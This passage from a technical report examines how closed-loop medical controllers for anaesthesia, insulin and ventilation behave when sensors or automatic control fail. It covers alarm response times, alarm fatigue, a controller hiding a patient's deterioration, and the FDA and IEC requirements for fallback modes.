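The system behaves much like an ordinary closed loop when the signal is perfect, and follows the model almost entirely when there is no signal. In simulated operations with two-minute bursts of interference, patients spent 99% of the time in the target range, compared with 71% when the controller used the monitor's reading directly. That result is probably optimistic, because the researchers tuned the software on the same simulated patients and scenario they used to test it. The model also predicts only the drug's effect, so the system needs the sensor to detect a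 patient's response to a painful part of the surgery.

| System | What happens to propofol when the signal is poor | Limits on estimated concentration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghent | Holds the last target concentration and alerts the nurse; automatic control resumes when the signal recovers | Maximum 15 µg/ml | Intensive care patients |
| AsisTIVA | Raises the target over time | Minimum 1.4 µg/ml, or 1.0 from age 80 | Surgical patients; on sale in Japan |
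| Wahlquist and colleagues | Shifts gradually from measurement to model | None described | Simulation only |

Van Heusden and colleagues propose keeping the estimated propofol concentration between 1.5 and 8 µg/ml, whatever the sensor reading. These limits don't suit every patient. One of their patients cleared propofol so slowly that the depth reading stayed low even at 1.5 µg/ml, and the team lowered the minimum to 1 µg/ml.

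AsisTIVA has no pain monitor, so it calculates the remifentanil dose from the relationship between propofol, remifentanil and the BIS. A single bad electrode that interrupts the BIS can therefore remove the feedback for both drugs. An electric scalpel can degrade all three loops at once, because it disturbs both the BIS and the monitor that guides rocuronium, which stimulates a nerve and counts the muscle's twitches.

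Many controllers add up past errors, so that a patient who stays slightly too lightly anaesthetised gradually gets more drug. If the syringe is empty, this total keeps growing while the pump delivers nothing, and the controller may give a large catch-up dose once someone replaces the syringe. Engineers call this windup. In van Heusden and colleagues' simulations, the simplest remedy steadily corrected the total whenever the pump could not deliver the calculated dose. It also performed well when a patient who had spent a long time at the minimum dose suddenly needed more. A more elaborate method with a mathematical guarantee of stability responded too weakly in that patient.

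### How quickly a patient wakes

How long anaesthesia lasts after a pump stops depends on how long the infusion has been running. Propofol leaves the blood quickly at first because the liver removes it and other tissues absorb it. After a long infusion, those tissues already hold more of the drug, so they absorb less and return more to the blood. The context-sensitive half-time is the time the blood concentration takes to halve after the end of an infusion that had kept it constant, and it increases with the length of the infusion.

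AsisTIVA estimates propofol with the Marsh model, a widely used set of equations that divides the body into three compartments. With that model's published values, the fraction of propofol left in the blood *t* minutes after the end of a three-hour infusion is approximately:

0.43 e^(−0.30*t*) + 0.43 e^(−0.030*t*) + 0.14 e^(−0.0024*t*)

The fraction reaches one half at about 9 minutes. The last term represents propofol that returns very slowly from tissues such as fat. The half-time grows with longer infusions because this term's share rises from 0.07 after one hour to 0.14 after three and 0.23 after eight.

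Halving time is a convenient benchmark, but the time to reach a concentration at which people wake matters more to the patient. Van Heusden and colleagues cite about 2.7 µg/ml, together with remifentanil, as enough to give a 95% chance that a patient will not respond to surgery, and about 1.6 µg/ml as the level at which patients woke after an infusion ended.

| Length of infusion | Time to halve | Time from 2.7 to 1.6 µg/ml | Time from 4.0 to 1.6 µg/ml |
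|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 minutes | 4 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 3 hours | 9 minutes | 5 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 8 hours | 12 minutes | 7 minutes | 25 minutes |

These are calculated blood concentrations, and concentrations in the brain lag a few minutes behind. Other propofol models give longer half-times, and a common textbook figure is up to 40 minutes after eight hours. The shorter times fit the planned wake-ups described at the start of the report.

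The length of the infusion matters most for deeply anaesthetised patients. After a pump failure, a patient at 4.0 µg/ml has more than twice as long if the infusion has run for eight hours rather than one, whereas a patient at 2.7 µg/ml gains only about three minutes. Because controllers are designed to avoid giving more drug than necessary, they may leave patients with less drug in the body when a pump fails. In Neckebroek and colleagues' study, the median estimated concentration was 1.7 to 1.8 µg/ml under automatic control and 2.6 µg/ml under manual control. Those patients needed only sedation, but the same reduction during surgery would shorten the time available after a failure.

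Brief interruptions matter less. In the same model, a one-minute syringe change after an hour of infusion lowers the blood concentration by about 14%, and a two-minute change lowers it by about 24%.

### Too much drug, and drug that never arrives

Holding the dose can also be dangerous, particularly during induction, when the controller gives propofol rapidly to put the patient to sleep. In a hypothetical case, the depth signal fails and the pump holds its rate at 30 mg/kg an hour, compared with the 10 mg/kg an hour that AsisTIVA uses once the patient has lost consciousness. The Marsh model predicts a blood concentration of about 6 µg/ml five minutes after the infusion began and 8 µg/ml after ten, which is van Heusden and colleagues' upper limit. An elderly patient's blood pressure could fall severely well before that.

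A system that holds a target concentration avoids this runaway, though the target could still be too high. Automatic induction normally reduces the risk of overdose. *Robotic Anesthesia*, a 2011 review, describes a trial in which 22 heart surgery patients under automatic control needed less propofol during induction and had less hypotension than 22 under manual control. If the signal fails during induction, the patient loses this benefit while the dose is changing fastest.

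Every fallback to a model also depends on the drug reaching the patient. If the cannula has slipped out of the vein, propofol may collect under the skin while the pump records it as delivered and the estimated concentration stays normal. A rising BIS would be one of the few warnings, and interference from an electric scalpel could hide it. The combination is especially dangerous because rocuronium given earlier may still be working, so the patient could be awake, in pain and unable to move.

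Waking during surgery is rare. The UK's national audit of accidental awareness counted 153 cases in 2011, or 1 in 15,414 general anaesthetics, according to NICE. This figure covers inhaled as well as intravenous drugs, so it is not a rate for failed pumps. It also includes only known cases, and some patients probably never report what they remember. The harm can outlast the operation, and the FDA summary lists post-traumatic stress disorder among the possible adverse effects of gas anaesthesia systems, whether manual or automatic.

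### How a gas machine leaves automatic control

Et Control has two fallbacks, and the fault determines which one it uses. GE Healthcare's *Aisys CS² Et Control option User's Reference Manual* lists the conditions for each.

| Response | Faults that trigger it | What the patient gets | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased flow | Measured breathing rate under 6 or over 40 a minute; no breaths detected; blocked, leaking or disconnected sampling line; unknown anaesthetic | Fresh gas at 6 litres a minute, with Et Control still active | Usually automatic; after a sampling-line leak, the anaesthetist restarts it |
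| Automatic exit | Missing or invalid gas measurements; low gas supply pressure; failed ventilator or vaporiser; mixed anaesthetics; failed sensor check; targets not reached; internal error | Manual control of fresh gas | The anaesthetist turns Et Control back on |

Increasing the flow makes the machine less dependent on its sensor. At 0.5 litres a minute, a setting that Et Control can use to save anaesthetic, the patient breathes mostly recycled gas, whose contents the machine has to measure. At 6 litres a minute, fresh gas flushes most of the exhaled gas out of the loop, so the patient inhales something close to the mixture the machine is making. The higher flow wastes anaesthetic but keeps the patient asleep while staff drain a water trap or reconnect a tube.

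The same response would be harmful if the vaporiser had failed, because a high flow of gas without anaesthetic would wash the drug out of the patient. GE's instructions for removing anaesthetic as fast as possible use this kind of flow, 10 litres a minute with the vaporiser off. The system therefore exits closed-loop control when the vaporiser fails.

The machine also checks its gas sensor by sampling the fresh gas directly and comparing the reading with the expected mixture. The check runs every three minutes and takes about 13 seconds, according to GE Healthcare's *Aisys CS2 Anesthesia Delivery System with End-tidal Control*. A sensor that drifts just after a check could give the controller wrong readings for nearly three minutes. That is probably tolerable, since the concentration in the body also changes over minutes.

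When an anaesthetist stops Et Control, manual control starts at values based on the targets, and the screen highlights the anaesthetic setting for them to confirm. If Et Control exits automatically, a medium-priority alarm prompts them to adjust the settings. They need to do this fairly soon because, if the target was 2% exhaled sevoflurane, for example, fresh gas containing 2% would probably not maintain it while the patient's body is still absorbing some of the drug.

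On rare occasions the anaesthetist could not make that adjustment. GE Healthcare's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2018) warned that after someone stopped Et Control, some machines with version 11 of the software no longer accepted changes to the gas and anaesthetic settings. The settings would suit the patient at first, but as the patient's needs changed, the patient could wake, develop low blood pressure or run short of oxygen, though GE knew of no injuries. Turning Et Control on and off again fixed the problem, but an anaesthetist who had not read the notice would be unlikely to guess this.

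The notice also described a second failed fallback in the same software: in one mode for patients who breathe for themselves, the ventilator would not start backup breaths if the patient stopped breathing after a series of lung-expanding breaths. GE knew of no injuries from this fault either. Both faults could go unnoticed in ordinary use because they appeared only when someone left automatic control or a patient stopped breathing.

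### How often clinicians took over

Few patients in the trials left automatic control before the end of the operation.

| Trial | Patients in the automatic group | Left automatic control or the trial early |
|---|---|---|
| AsisTIVA | 60 | 1 (2%) |
| Et Control, main US trial | 104 who had surgery | 3 (3%) |
| Et Control, pilot trial | 16 | 1 (6%) |
| Vancouver propofol system | 45 | 3 (7%) |

The categories differ somewhat. The Vancouver figure counts patients whose propofol was set by a model without feedback for all or part of the operation, so some of them may never have started automatic control. The FDA summary gives no reasons for the three withdrawals in the main Et Control trial, and Nagata and colleagues give none for their one discontinued case. The AsisTIVA figure comes from only 60 patients, so the true rate could be as high as about 9%.

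These trials also left out some of the hardest cases. The main Et Control trial excluded emergencies, heart bypass and open chest surgery, and AsisTIVA's trial excluded heart surgery and patients whom the surgical team planned to cool. GE advises against using the Et Control software in operations that disturb the lungs because the software would repeatedly switch to increased flow.

Brief losses of automatic control, like those in the Ghent study, were probably much more common than these withdrawals. In that study, a nurse could also take over if the controller began alternating between giving too much and too little drug, which the researchers counted as a system failure.

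Manual control was less steady, but the trials found little evidence that it harmed patients. In the main Et Control trial, exhaled anaesthetic stayed close to its steady level 92% of the time with the software and 81% without it, and about a third of patients in each group had an adverse event. In the AsisTIVA trial, sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation were all adequate for 87% of the operation under automatic control and 65% under manual control, and nobody in either group had a severe adverse event. As in the ACTiVE ventilator trial, the manual groups are a best case for fallback, because someone who takes over from a failed controller an hour into surgery has to work out how the patient responds to each drug while the drug level may already be changing.

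## Do alarms bring someone in time?

An alarm usually brings someone in time to deal with a frozen ventilator controller or a lost glucose sensor, but it may not if the ventilator itself has stopped. Nurses in one children's intensive care unit who were out of the room took a median of 3.3 minutes to check on a patient after an alarm, and longer if that patient had recently had many alarms that needed no action. Users of automated insulin pumps normally have hours to respond, but more than a third say they often or always ignore alerts. Some patients get worse without any alarm, because the controller keeps the reading normal by giving more treatment.

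### Adding up the time

A fallback to a person works only if that person hears the alarm, believes it and corrects the problem before the patient comes to harm:

Detection + notification + response + correction < time the patient can tolerate

Detection is the time the device takes to recognise the fault, and notification is the time it then takes to give a signal someone can notice. Response lasts until a person reaches the patient or the patient wakes up and acts, and correction lasts until treatment is working again. The FDA advises manufacturers to allow for the user's reaction time when a fallback depends on the user.

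The table applies this sum to three faults. Asterisks mark assumed values.

| | Frozen oxygen controller | Stopped ventilator | Blocked insulin tube, 1 unit an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and notification | 30 seconds | Up to 30 seconds | 3 hours |
| Response | 3.3 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 30 minutes* |
| Correction | 1 minute* | 30 seconds* | 1 hour* |
| Total | About 5 minutes | About 4 minutes | About 4.5 hours |
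| Time the patient can tolerate | Probably hours, if stable | About 160 seconds for a child | 5.8 hours to reach 300 mg/dL |

When a ventilator stops, a 3.3-minute response alone takes longer than the child can tolerate. That figure comes from patient monitor alarms, and nurses may respond faster to a ventilator alarm. A quarter of the responses took less than 48 seconds, which would have been soon enough, and another quarter took more than 14 minutes. The blocked insulin tube leaves a little over an hour to spare, so if the user slept through the alarm for two hours, their blood glucose would probably pass 300 mg/dL.

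### How a pump tries to wake its user

An unanswered alert on the MiniMed 780G gets more intrusive over ten minutes. According to Medtronic's technical guide, the pump beeps, vibrates or does both for the first five minutes, depending on the user's settings. From the sixth minute it does both, even if the user chose vibration alone. At ten minutes it adds a siren.

A ten-minute delay matters little after most sensor failures. The user in the 2 a.m. example, who was short of 0.7 units an hour, would miss about 0.12 units in that time, enough to lower glucose by 6 mg/dL. The delay matters more when glucose is already below 54 mg/dL, which also triggers an alert that can escalate to a siren.

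The siren sounds only if nobody has cleared the alert, so a user who clears it half asleep stops the escalation even if the sensor is still not working. Medtronic's list of alerts that can escalate includes a lost sensor signal, an expired sensor and a request for a fingerstick. It does not include leaving automated mode itself, although several of the listed problems can cause that.

### How devices rank alarms

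The international alarm standard, IEC 60601-1-8, ranks alarms by how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen. A high-priority alarm requires an immediate response and a medium-priority alarm a prompt one, while a low-priority alarm only makes staff aware of a condition. The standard also defines an actionable alarm, which Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) describe in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* as one that requires intervention, within a time that depends on its priority, to prevent or counteract deterioration.

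INTELLiVENT-ASV follows this logic by giving a failed flow sensor high priority and a frozen outer controller medium priority. Patient monitors often use colours instead. On the monitors in one Berlin hospital, red means a possible threat to life and yellow means a vital sign has crossed a limit. Technical alarms, such as the one for a detached heart electrode, form a separate group.

A detached sensor on a closed-loop device can stop the controller. Staff who have learned to leave technical alarms until later may underestimate the urgency, because a detached electrode on an ordinary monitor is mostly a nuisance.

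### What intensive care staff hear

*Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* (Wunderlich, Frey and colleagues, 2024) analysed 113 days of monitor logs from that Berlin hospital in the winter of 2020–21. Two ordinary intensive care units averaged about 122 alarms per bed per day, about 11 of them red, and two temporary COVID-19 units averaged 151. At the lower rate, a nurse with two patients would get an alarm about every six minutes.

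These counts leave out alarms from ventilators, infusion pumps and dialysis machines, so the actual number of alarms was higher. Staff in the COVID-19 units also needed about 30 seconds to put on protective equipment before they could enter a room. If a patient's ventilator has stopped, that delay could use up much of the time available to respond.

Most alarms need no action. Klopfenstein and colleagues report that under 23% of alarms in intensive care are actionable. The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reports that 72 to 99% of alarms were nonactionable in earlier studies, and up to 94% in more recent reviews. At 23%, about 28 of the 122 alarms a day at one Berlin bed would have needed action.

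The share of alarms that are actionable varies greatly by type. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 40 children and their nurses at a US hospital for 210 hours. In intensive care, only 1% of heart rate alarms were actionable, compared with 39% of oxygen saturation alarms and 7 of the 14 alarms for exhaled carbon dioxide. Ventilator controllers rely on the last two signals, so their alarms are probably more informative than monitor alarms overall.

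### Do useless alarms slow the response?

Nurses can become slower to respond, or stop responding, after many alarms that need no action. Researchers call this alarm fatigue. Bonafide and colleagues looked for it by timing how long a nurse took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm, and counting how many of that patient's alarms in the two hours before it had needed no action. They timed responses only to alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room.

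| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, median response | Intensive care, time to answer 75% of alarms | General ward, median response | General ward, time to answer 75% of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

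The tenfold rise in intensive care depends on a 16-minute figure that comes from only 27 alarms. A statistical model of the same data gave a smaller increase, from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes. The study could not adjust for workload, and a patient whose monitor alarms constantly may keep a nurse busy in other ways. Some nurses may also have correctly learned that a particular child's alarms were nearly always caused by movement.

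A later video study by the same group, covering 100 children and 38 nurses over 551 hours, is more reassuring. Nurses took an average of seven minutes to respond to alarms overall but under one minute to respond to actionable ones, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* They seem to have been good at judging which alarms mattered. However, the average for actionable alarms may be based on very few cases, since only 1% of ward alarms in the earlier study were actionable.

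Nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Response time rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift. If that increase compounds, response time triples in eight hours.

Nurses' skill at recognising alarms for lethal heart rhythms may not help much when a controller freezes. A lethal rhythm has its own alarm, but the first sign that an oxygen controller has frozen is a lost sensor signal, which nurses have good reason to associate with a moving patient or a loose clip.

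Alarm fatigue has contributed to deaths. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026), a review of 13 studies, describes fatal cases in which nurses did not respond to low-heart-rate alarms. In another case, someone turned off a patient's alarms after surgery and nobody turned them back on, so staff missed the breathing problems that killed the patient. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a survey of 92 nursing staff in São Paulo, 17 (18%) said they had experienced an adverse event related to an alarm. Neither source gives the rate of such events per alarm or per patient.

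### Alerts at home

In a survey of 838 adults with type 1 diabetes, those on automated insulin pumps reported more alerts than those who only wore a sensor (Everett, Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*).

| | Sensor only | Sensor and pump, manual mode | Sensor and pump, automated mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts several times a day | 32% | 35% | 49% |
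| Often or always find alerts disruptive | 21% | 30% | 32% |
| Often or always ignore alerts | 20% | 28% | 36% |

Wearing a pump as well as a sensor does not explain the whole difference, because people in manual mode wear both and reported alerts less often. The controller's own alerts may account for some of the rest. But the manual-mode group had only 79 people, and only 18% of those invited answered the survey. People who find alerts annoying may have been more likely to reply.

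Ignoring an alert can be reasonable. If glucose is high after lunch and the controller is already giving more insulin, the user may have nothing to do. But users who get used to ignoring such alerts risk ignoring one about a failed sensor too.

Parents of children with diabetes often have to respond to alarms at night. Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, cite a survey in which about 25% of parents and caregivers admitted not responding when sensor alarms went off repeatedly. In a study of parents' sleep, alarm fatigue affected 60%. One common cause is a false low reading when a child lies on the sensor, because this reduces glucose in the fluid around its tip.

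Several studies in the same review, however, found that diabetes technology improved sleep, and automated pumps can reduce night-time interruptions by preventing high and low blood sugar. The 780G exits automated mode overnight about once every three weeks, so these exits can explain only a small part of the broken sleep. Giza and colleagues note that nobody knows how many sensor alarms children and their parents receive on average.

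### Why a good detector still gives mostly false alarms

When a fault is rare, even a sensitive detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a pump checks once a day for a failed infusion set, and sets fail on 1.3% of days, the rate in the iLet's main trial. The detector catches 95% of failures but also gives a false alarm on 5% of days when the set is working.

Over 1,000 days, the user has 13 failures and 987 days without one:

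True alarms: 13 × 0.95 = 12.4

False alarms: 987 × 0.05 = 49.4

Share of alarms that are true: 12.4 ÷ (12.4 + 49.4) = 20%

Four out of five alarms are false, although the detector is right on 95% of days. More frequent checks can make this worse. If the pump checked every hour and gave a false alarm on only 1% of checks, the user would get about 240 false alarms in the same period, and about 19 out of 20 alarms would be false.

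Suppose the designer made the daily detector stricter, which cut false alarms to 1% of days but also reduced the share of failures it caught to 80%. Over 1,000 days, the user would get about 10 true alarms and 10 false ones, but the detector would miss 2.6 failures, up from 0.65.

The stricter detector could still be safer. If the user acted on 90% of its alarms but only 60% of the original detector's, they would deal with about 9 failures instead of 7. These response rates are assumed, but they show why a designer needs to know how people will respond to an alarm threshold before choosing it.

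### When the controller hides the problem

A closed-loop controller can keep a patient's reading normal while the patient gets worse. Without the controller, an alarm would sound when the reading changed, or staff would notice that they had to keep raising the dose. Automatic control can remove both signs, and the FDA warns that automatic changes in treatment could go unnoticed and delay the detection of deterioration.

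Suppose a ventilated patient has pneumonia and the low-oxygen alarm is at 90%. The controller holds SpO2 at 94% all night, but to do so it raises FiO2:

| Time | SpO2 | FiO2 | SpO2 ÷ FiO2 | Low-oxygen alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 p.m. | 94% | 30% | 313 | Silent |
| 2 a.m. | 94% | 50% | 188 | Silent |
| 6 a.m. | 94% | 80% | 118 | Silent |

The patient's lungs are transferring oxygen much less effectively at 6 a.m. than at 10 p.m., but SpO2 alone does not show this because the controller has been raising FiO2 to compensate. The alarm sounds only after FiO2 has reached 100%. By then the patient can't tolerate as long an interruption, so the same four-minute response to a stopped ventilator is more dangerous than it would have been at 10 p.m.

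An insulin pump can mask a partial leak in a similar way. If a third of the insulin runs onto the skin, the controller can deliver 50% more and keep glucose steady. Glucose rises only when the leak gets worse or the controller reaches its maximum dose.

FDA recommends that devices show how much treatment they are giving and have given, with alarms where necessary. It also recommends that they warn the user when they approach safe limits, for example if delivery has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. INTELLiVENT-ASV has an alarm for a controller at its limit, but the alarm is low priority, so a busy nurse may leave it until last. An alarm on the trend in dose could sound earlier. In the example, an alarm set to trigger when FiO2 had risen by 20 percentage points in four hours would alert staff at 2 a.m.

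### What the remedies achieve

Delaying an alarm until a problem has persisted filters out brief disturbances. Giza and colleagues describe a study of hypothetical alarms for a narrower glucose range than the usual 70 to 180 mg/dL. Those alarms would have sounded 22 to 41% more often than alarms for the usual range, but requiring three consecutive readings on each side of the threshold reduced the increase.

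An alarm that requires three readings at five-minute intervals sounds ten minutes later than one that requires a single reading. In that time, glucose falling at 2 mg/dL a minute would drop another 20 mg/dL, from 70 to 50. For oxygen, even a one-minute delay can be too long. Half of the signal gaps in Langanky and colleagues' preterm infants lasted less than 51 seconds, so a one-minute delay would have prevented more than half of the alarms for a lost signal. Many of those gaps occurred while the infant was already short of oxygen.

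Removing alerts altogether can also do harm. In one study that Giza and colleagues cite, 47 children and adolescents moved to a glucose sensor with optional alarms. Over 14 days, they had fewer episodes of low glucose and spent more time in range. Some clinicians still advise users to set extreme thresholds to avoid nuisance alarms, which risks losing some of this benefit. Designers can more safely remove alerts that require no useful action. Reducing forced exits from automated mode can only partly solve the problem of frequent alerts. Exits on the 780G are down to about one a week, but half of automated pump users in Everett and colleagues' survey still get alerts several times a day.

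Hospitals have tried training staff and changing default alarm limits, with modest results. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses handled 39% of alarms effectively before receiving a manual and 47% afterwards. They still silenced, ignored, delayed or switched off more than half without dealing with the cause. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a pilot project with 24 nurses, a quarter of whom still did not adjust alarm limits after training. Bråberg and colleagues cite another study in which training did reduce alarm fatigue. Klopfenstein and colleagues say it is not known whether cutting alarms that require no action reduces fatigue or improves responses.

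Alarms on treatment dose are meant to reveal hidden deterioration, but they add to the total number of alarms. Botta and colleagues suggest that an alarm for high FiO2 was one source of the extra alarms they counted with INTELLiVENT-ASV. The average difference of 5.5 alarms in three hours would amount to 44 a day, on top of the roughly 122 a day per bed from the Berlin monitors. A few patients accounted for much of this difference, since the medians were 2 alarms with automation and 0 without. Botta and colleagues did not measure whether the extra alarms helped staff notice deterioration sooner, and their patients were mostly stable.

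## What do regulators require of a fallback?

Regulators require makers of closed-loop devices to keep the patient safe when automatic control stops, but they rarely specify what the device should do. The clearest binding rules are American and require insulin controllers and pumps that can work with other makers' equipment to continue treatment safely when communication fails. The FDA's 2023 guidance is far more detailed but not binding. In the European Union, the device regulation requires makers to limit the harm from a single fault. The AI Act also requires that people be able to halt a high-risk AI system "in a safe state", but does not define the phrase.

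### The international standard

IEC 60601-1-10, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets out how manufacturers should analyse, design and test a closed-loop controller. Since its first edition (IEC, 2007), it has covered controllers of every type, including neural networks. A learned controller, whose rule for setting treatment comes from machine learning, is therefore not exempt.

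Clause 8.2.2.3 of the standard covers fallback modes, as part of the specifications that the manufacturer draws up for the equipment. The standard's definition of a fallback mode does not specify whether treatment continues, so it includes both a ventilator that keeps giving breaths on its last settings and a pump that delivers nothing. Whether either is acceptable depends on the manufacturer's risk analysis.

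The definition is also limited to stops that follow a detected fault. If a nurse switches the controller off because its doses look wrong, the device has not entered a fallback mode in the standard's sense, although the patient needs treatment just as much. Manufacturers must take this case just as seriously. In a fault that GE Healthcare reported in 2018, some anaesthesia machines stopped accepting changes to their settings after someone had turned automatic control off.

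Some devices that look like closed-loop controllers fall outside the standard. The second of two amendments included in IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020) clarifies the boundary. According to IEC, a machine that stops an opioid infusion when the patient's breathing slows, but leaves a person to restart it, is only a safety interlock. If the machine also restarts the infusion itself, it is a closed-loop controller. By that test, an insulin pump that suspends delivery before a predicted glucose low and resumes it afterwards is also a closed-loop controller. A device that falls back to this simpler automatic mode would then need another fallback in case that mode fails.

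The amendment also covers fallbacks that depend on a mathematical model of the patient, such as holding an estimated propofol concentration. A manufacturer that uses a model of how patients respond must justify it, identify its limits and characterise its uncertainty, including how much patients differ.

Every device under the standard must be able to log its target, its output, the measurement it controls and any other patient measurement it uses. In the 2 a.m. example, this log would show the glucose readings stopping and the insulin rate falling from 1.6 to 0.9 units an hour. It might not show whether the pump or the user changed the rate, because mode changes are not among the data a device must be able to log.

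None of this binds a manufacturer by itself. In the standard, "shall" marks what a device must do to comply, but IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use. Governments can give them more weight. The FDA keeps a list of recognised standards that manufacturers can use to support an application. In Europe, a standard can become "harmonised", and a device that follows it is then legally presumed to meet the matching requirements.

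SIST's *Medical electrical equipment* (2008), the Slovenian edition of the European version of IEC 60601-1-10, describes compliance with the standard as "one means of conformity" with the device directive then in force. The Medical Device Regulation has since replaced that directive, and the standard is not yet harmonised under the new law, according to *Closed-loop systems*, a guide from the regulatory consultancy Johner Institute. Manufacturers can still use the standard as evidence of good practice. A working group has drafted a second edition, according to ISO's project page, *Medical electrical equipment*.

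### What the FDA advises

The FDA's September 2023 guidance builds on the international standard and adds more about the person who has to take over. The guidance is not binding. The FDA uses "should" for recommendations, and manufacturers can take another approach if it satisfies the law. But the FDA also reviews their applications, so a company that departs from the guidance will probably have to explain why.

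In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to design devices that detect unsafe conditions and have procedures for tolerating faults. Industry comments led the agency to make its advice on sensors more specific. *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that Medtronic's respiratory division asked the agency to add sensor failure to the listed risks, and GE asked it to add calibration drift. The final version covers both and suggests that some devices should monitor their sensors and switch to a backup sensor or a fallback mode when needed. Drift is harder to detect than a lost signal because a drifting sensor still gives plausible readings.

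A device in fallback should not hinder the user from safely taking over treatment. Manufacturers should consider the user's reaction time, training and access to the necessary controls. Poor access could easily prevent a takeover. For example, a parent may reach a child's pump within a minute of the alarm but be unable to help if the controls are on a locked phone.

In the guidance's one worked example, a device delivering a drug under automatic control has a problem it cannot resolve, such as a disconnected sensor. It alerts the user and changes to open loop, where treatment continues "at a pre-determined level". The screen should show why the mode changed, how to fix the problem, how much drug the patient received under automatic control, and the history of their vital signs.

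Before automatic control resumes, the device should also prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime. Suppose the pump user in the earlier example injects 3 units of insulin during an interruption. If the controller has no record of the injection and glucose is still high when it restarts, it could deliver another 3 units, which would eventually lower glucose by a further 150 mg/dL. Medtronic handles this risk on the 780G by warning users to wait before they resume automated mode.

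The FDA leaves the choice of the predetermined level in the example to the manufacturer, who has to consider the patients, the setting and the drug.

Users should also be able to tell which mode the device is in now and which modes it has been in. Manufacturers should define the conditions for each change of mode and show them on the screen. It can be hard to kethe display consistent with what the controller is doing. In INTELLiVENT-ASV, for example, the rotating blue circle in some cases keeps turning while the controllers are paused.

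The FDA recommends a fuller log than the standard requires, including every change of mode, entry into fallback, the number of times clinicians intervened and anything the user entered. In the 2 a.m. example, this log would show who or what ended automated mode.

When a fallback relies on a person, the manufacturer should verify that users can respond and carry out the expected tasks. If the instructions tell users to recognise an emerging danger and step in, test results should show that this is an adequate safety measure. The FDA warns that some errors involving automation may appear only in real use, so it recommends that clinical studies record how users respond when faults occur and the device enters fallback.

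Such studies will often produce little evidence about the fallback, because faults are rare. If 2% of patients had a fault, a trial of 100 patients would include about two takeovers. Most of the evidence would have to come from simulations, which have limits that the FDA describes.

Some of the duties behind this advice are binding. The FDA's quality rules, 21 CFR part 820, require manufacturers to verify and validate their designs but do not prescribe a particular fallback. Since 2 February 2026 the rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management, making this formerly voluntary standard part of US law. IEC 60601-1-10 has not become part of US law.

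### Binding US rules for insulin devices

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Many class II (medium-risk) devices must meet special controls, which are binding requirements for one type of device. In December 2019 the agency created a class II category for interoperable automated glycemic controllers, starting with Tandem's Control-IQ, and FDA (2022) added the category to federal regulations as 21 CFR 862.1356. The regulation, which Innolitics reproduces, describes a device that calculates drug doses from glucose and other inputs and commands a connected pump to deliver them.

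The controller, sensor and pump can come from different companies, so a broken connection between them is a hazard. Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller* quotes the FDA's warning that lost communication could lead to incorrect insulin delivery. The FDA's special controls require measures to ensure that "safe therapy is maintained" when communication is interrupted, lost or re-established. Tests must show that the device properly handles and logs critical events, such as a blocked tube, while communication is down.

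A matching regulation, 21 CFR 880.5730, covers pumps that accept commands from a separate controller. It also requires safe therapy to continue, for example by having the pump return to a preprogrammed safe rate.

Both devices need the rule because either may be the only one still working. If a phone running the controller loses power, only the pump can keep insulin flowing. When the connection returns, the controller must check what the pump delivered in the meantime. In the 2 a.m. example, a controller that calculated an hour's delivery from its last command would count 1.6 units when the user had received 0.9. The 0.7-unit error would be enough to change glucose by 35 mg/dL.

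The regulations do not define safe therapy, and the FDA has cleared controllers in this category with quite different fallbacks. Without sensor readings, the Omnipod 5 delivers no more than the preset basal rate, according to another clearance summary on Innolitics, whereas the iLet eventually stops delivering insulin. Maintaining safe therapy evidently does not require delivering insulin indefinitely.

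The rules also allow different approaches to when automated mode should end. The FDA cleared an earlier Omnipod 5 design that forced an exit after prolonged maximum dosing, and the December 2025 update that removed this exit went through the same regulation, according to Innolitics.

A preprogrammed rate stays safe only if someone keeps it up to date. The special controls bind the manufacturer, but the user or clinic chooses the rate. A manufacturer could therefore pass every communication test while some users' pumps fall back to rates that are years out of date.

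These special controls don't cover ventilators or anaesthesia machines, and they don't cover every insulin pump. The FDA approved the MiniMed 670G as a complete system through premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk class, in which it judges each product individually.

### What the ventilator standard adds

Critical care ventilators have their own international standard, ISO 80601-2-12. The Johner Institute quotes the standard's general position that ventilators are not physiologic closed-loop control systems. Ventilators contain many feedback loops, but most of them control the machine. The review *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* distinguishes loops that regulate something in the device, such as the oxygen content of the gas it delivers, from loops that regulate something in the patient.

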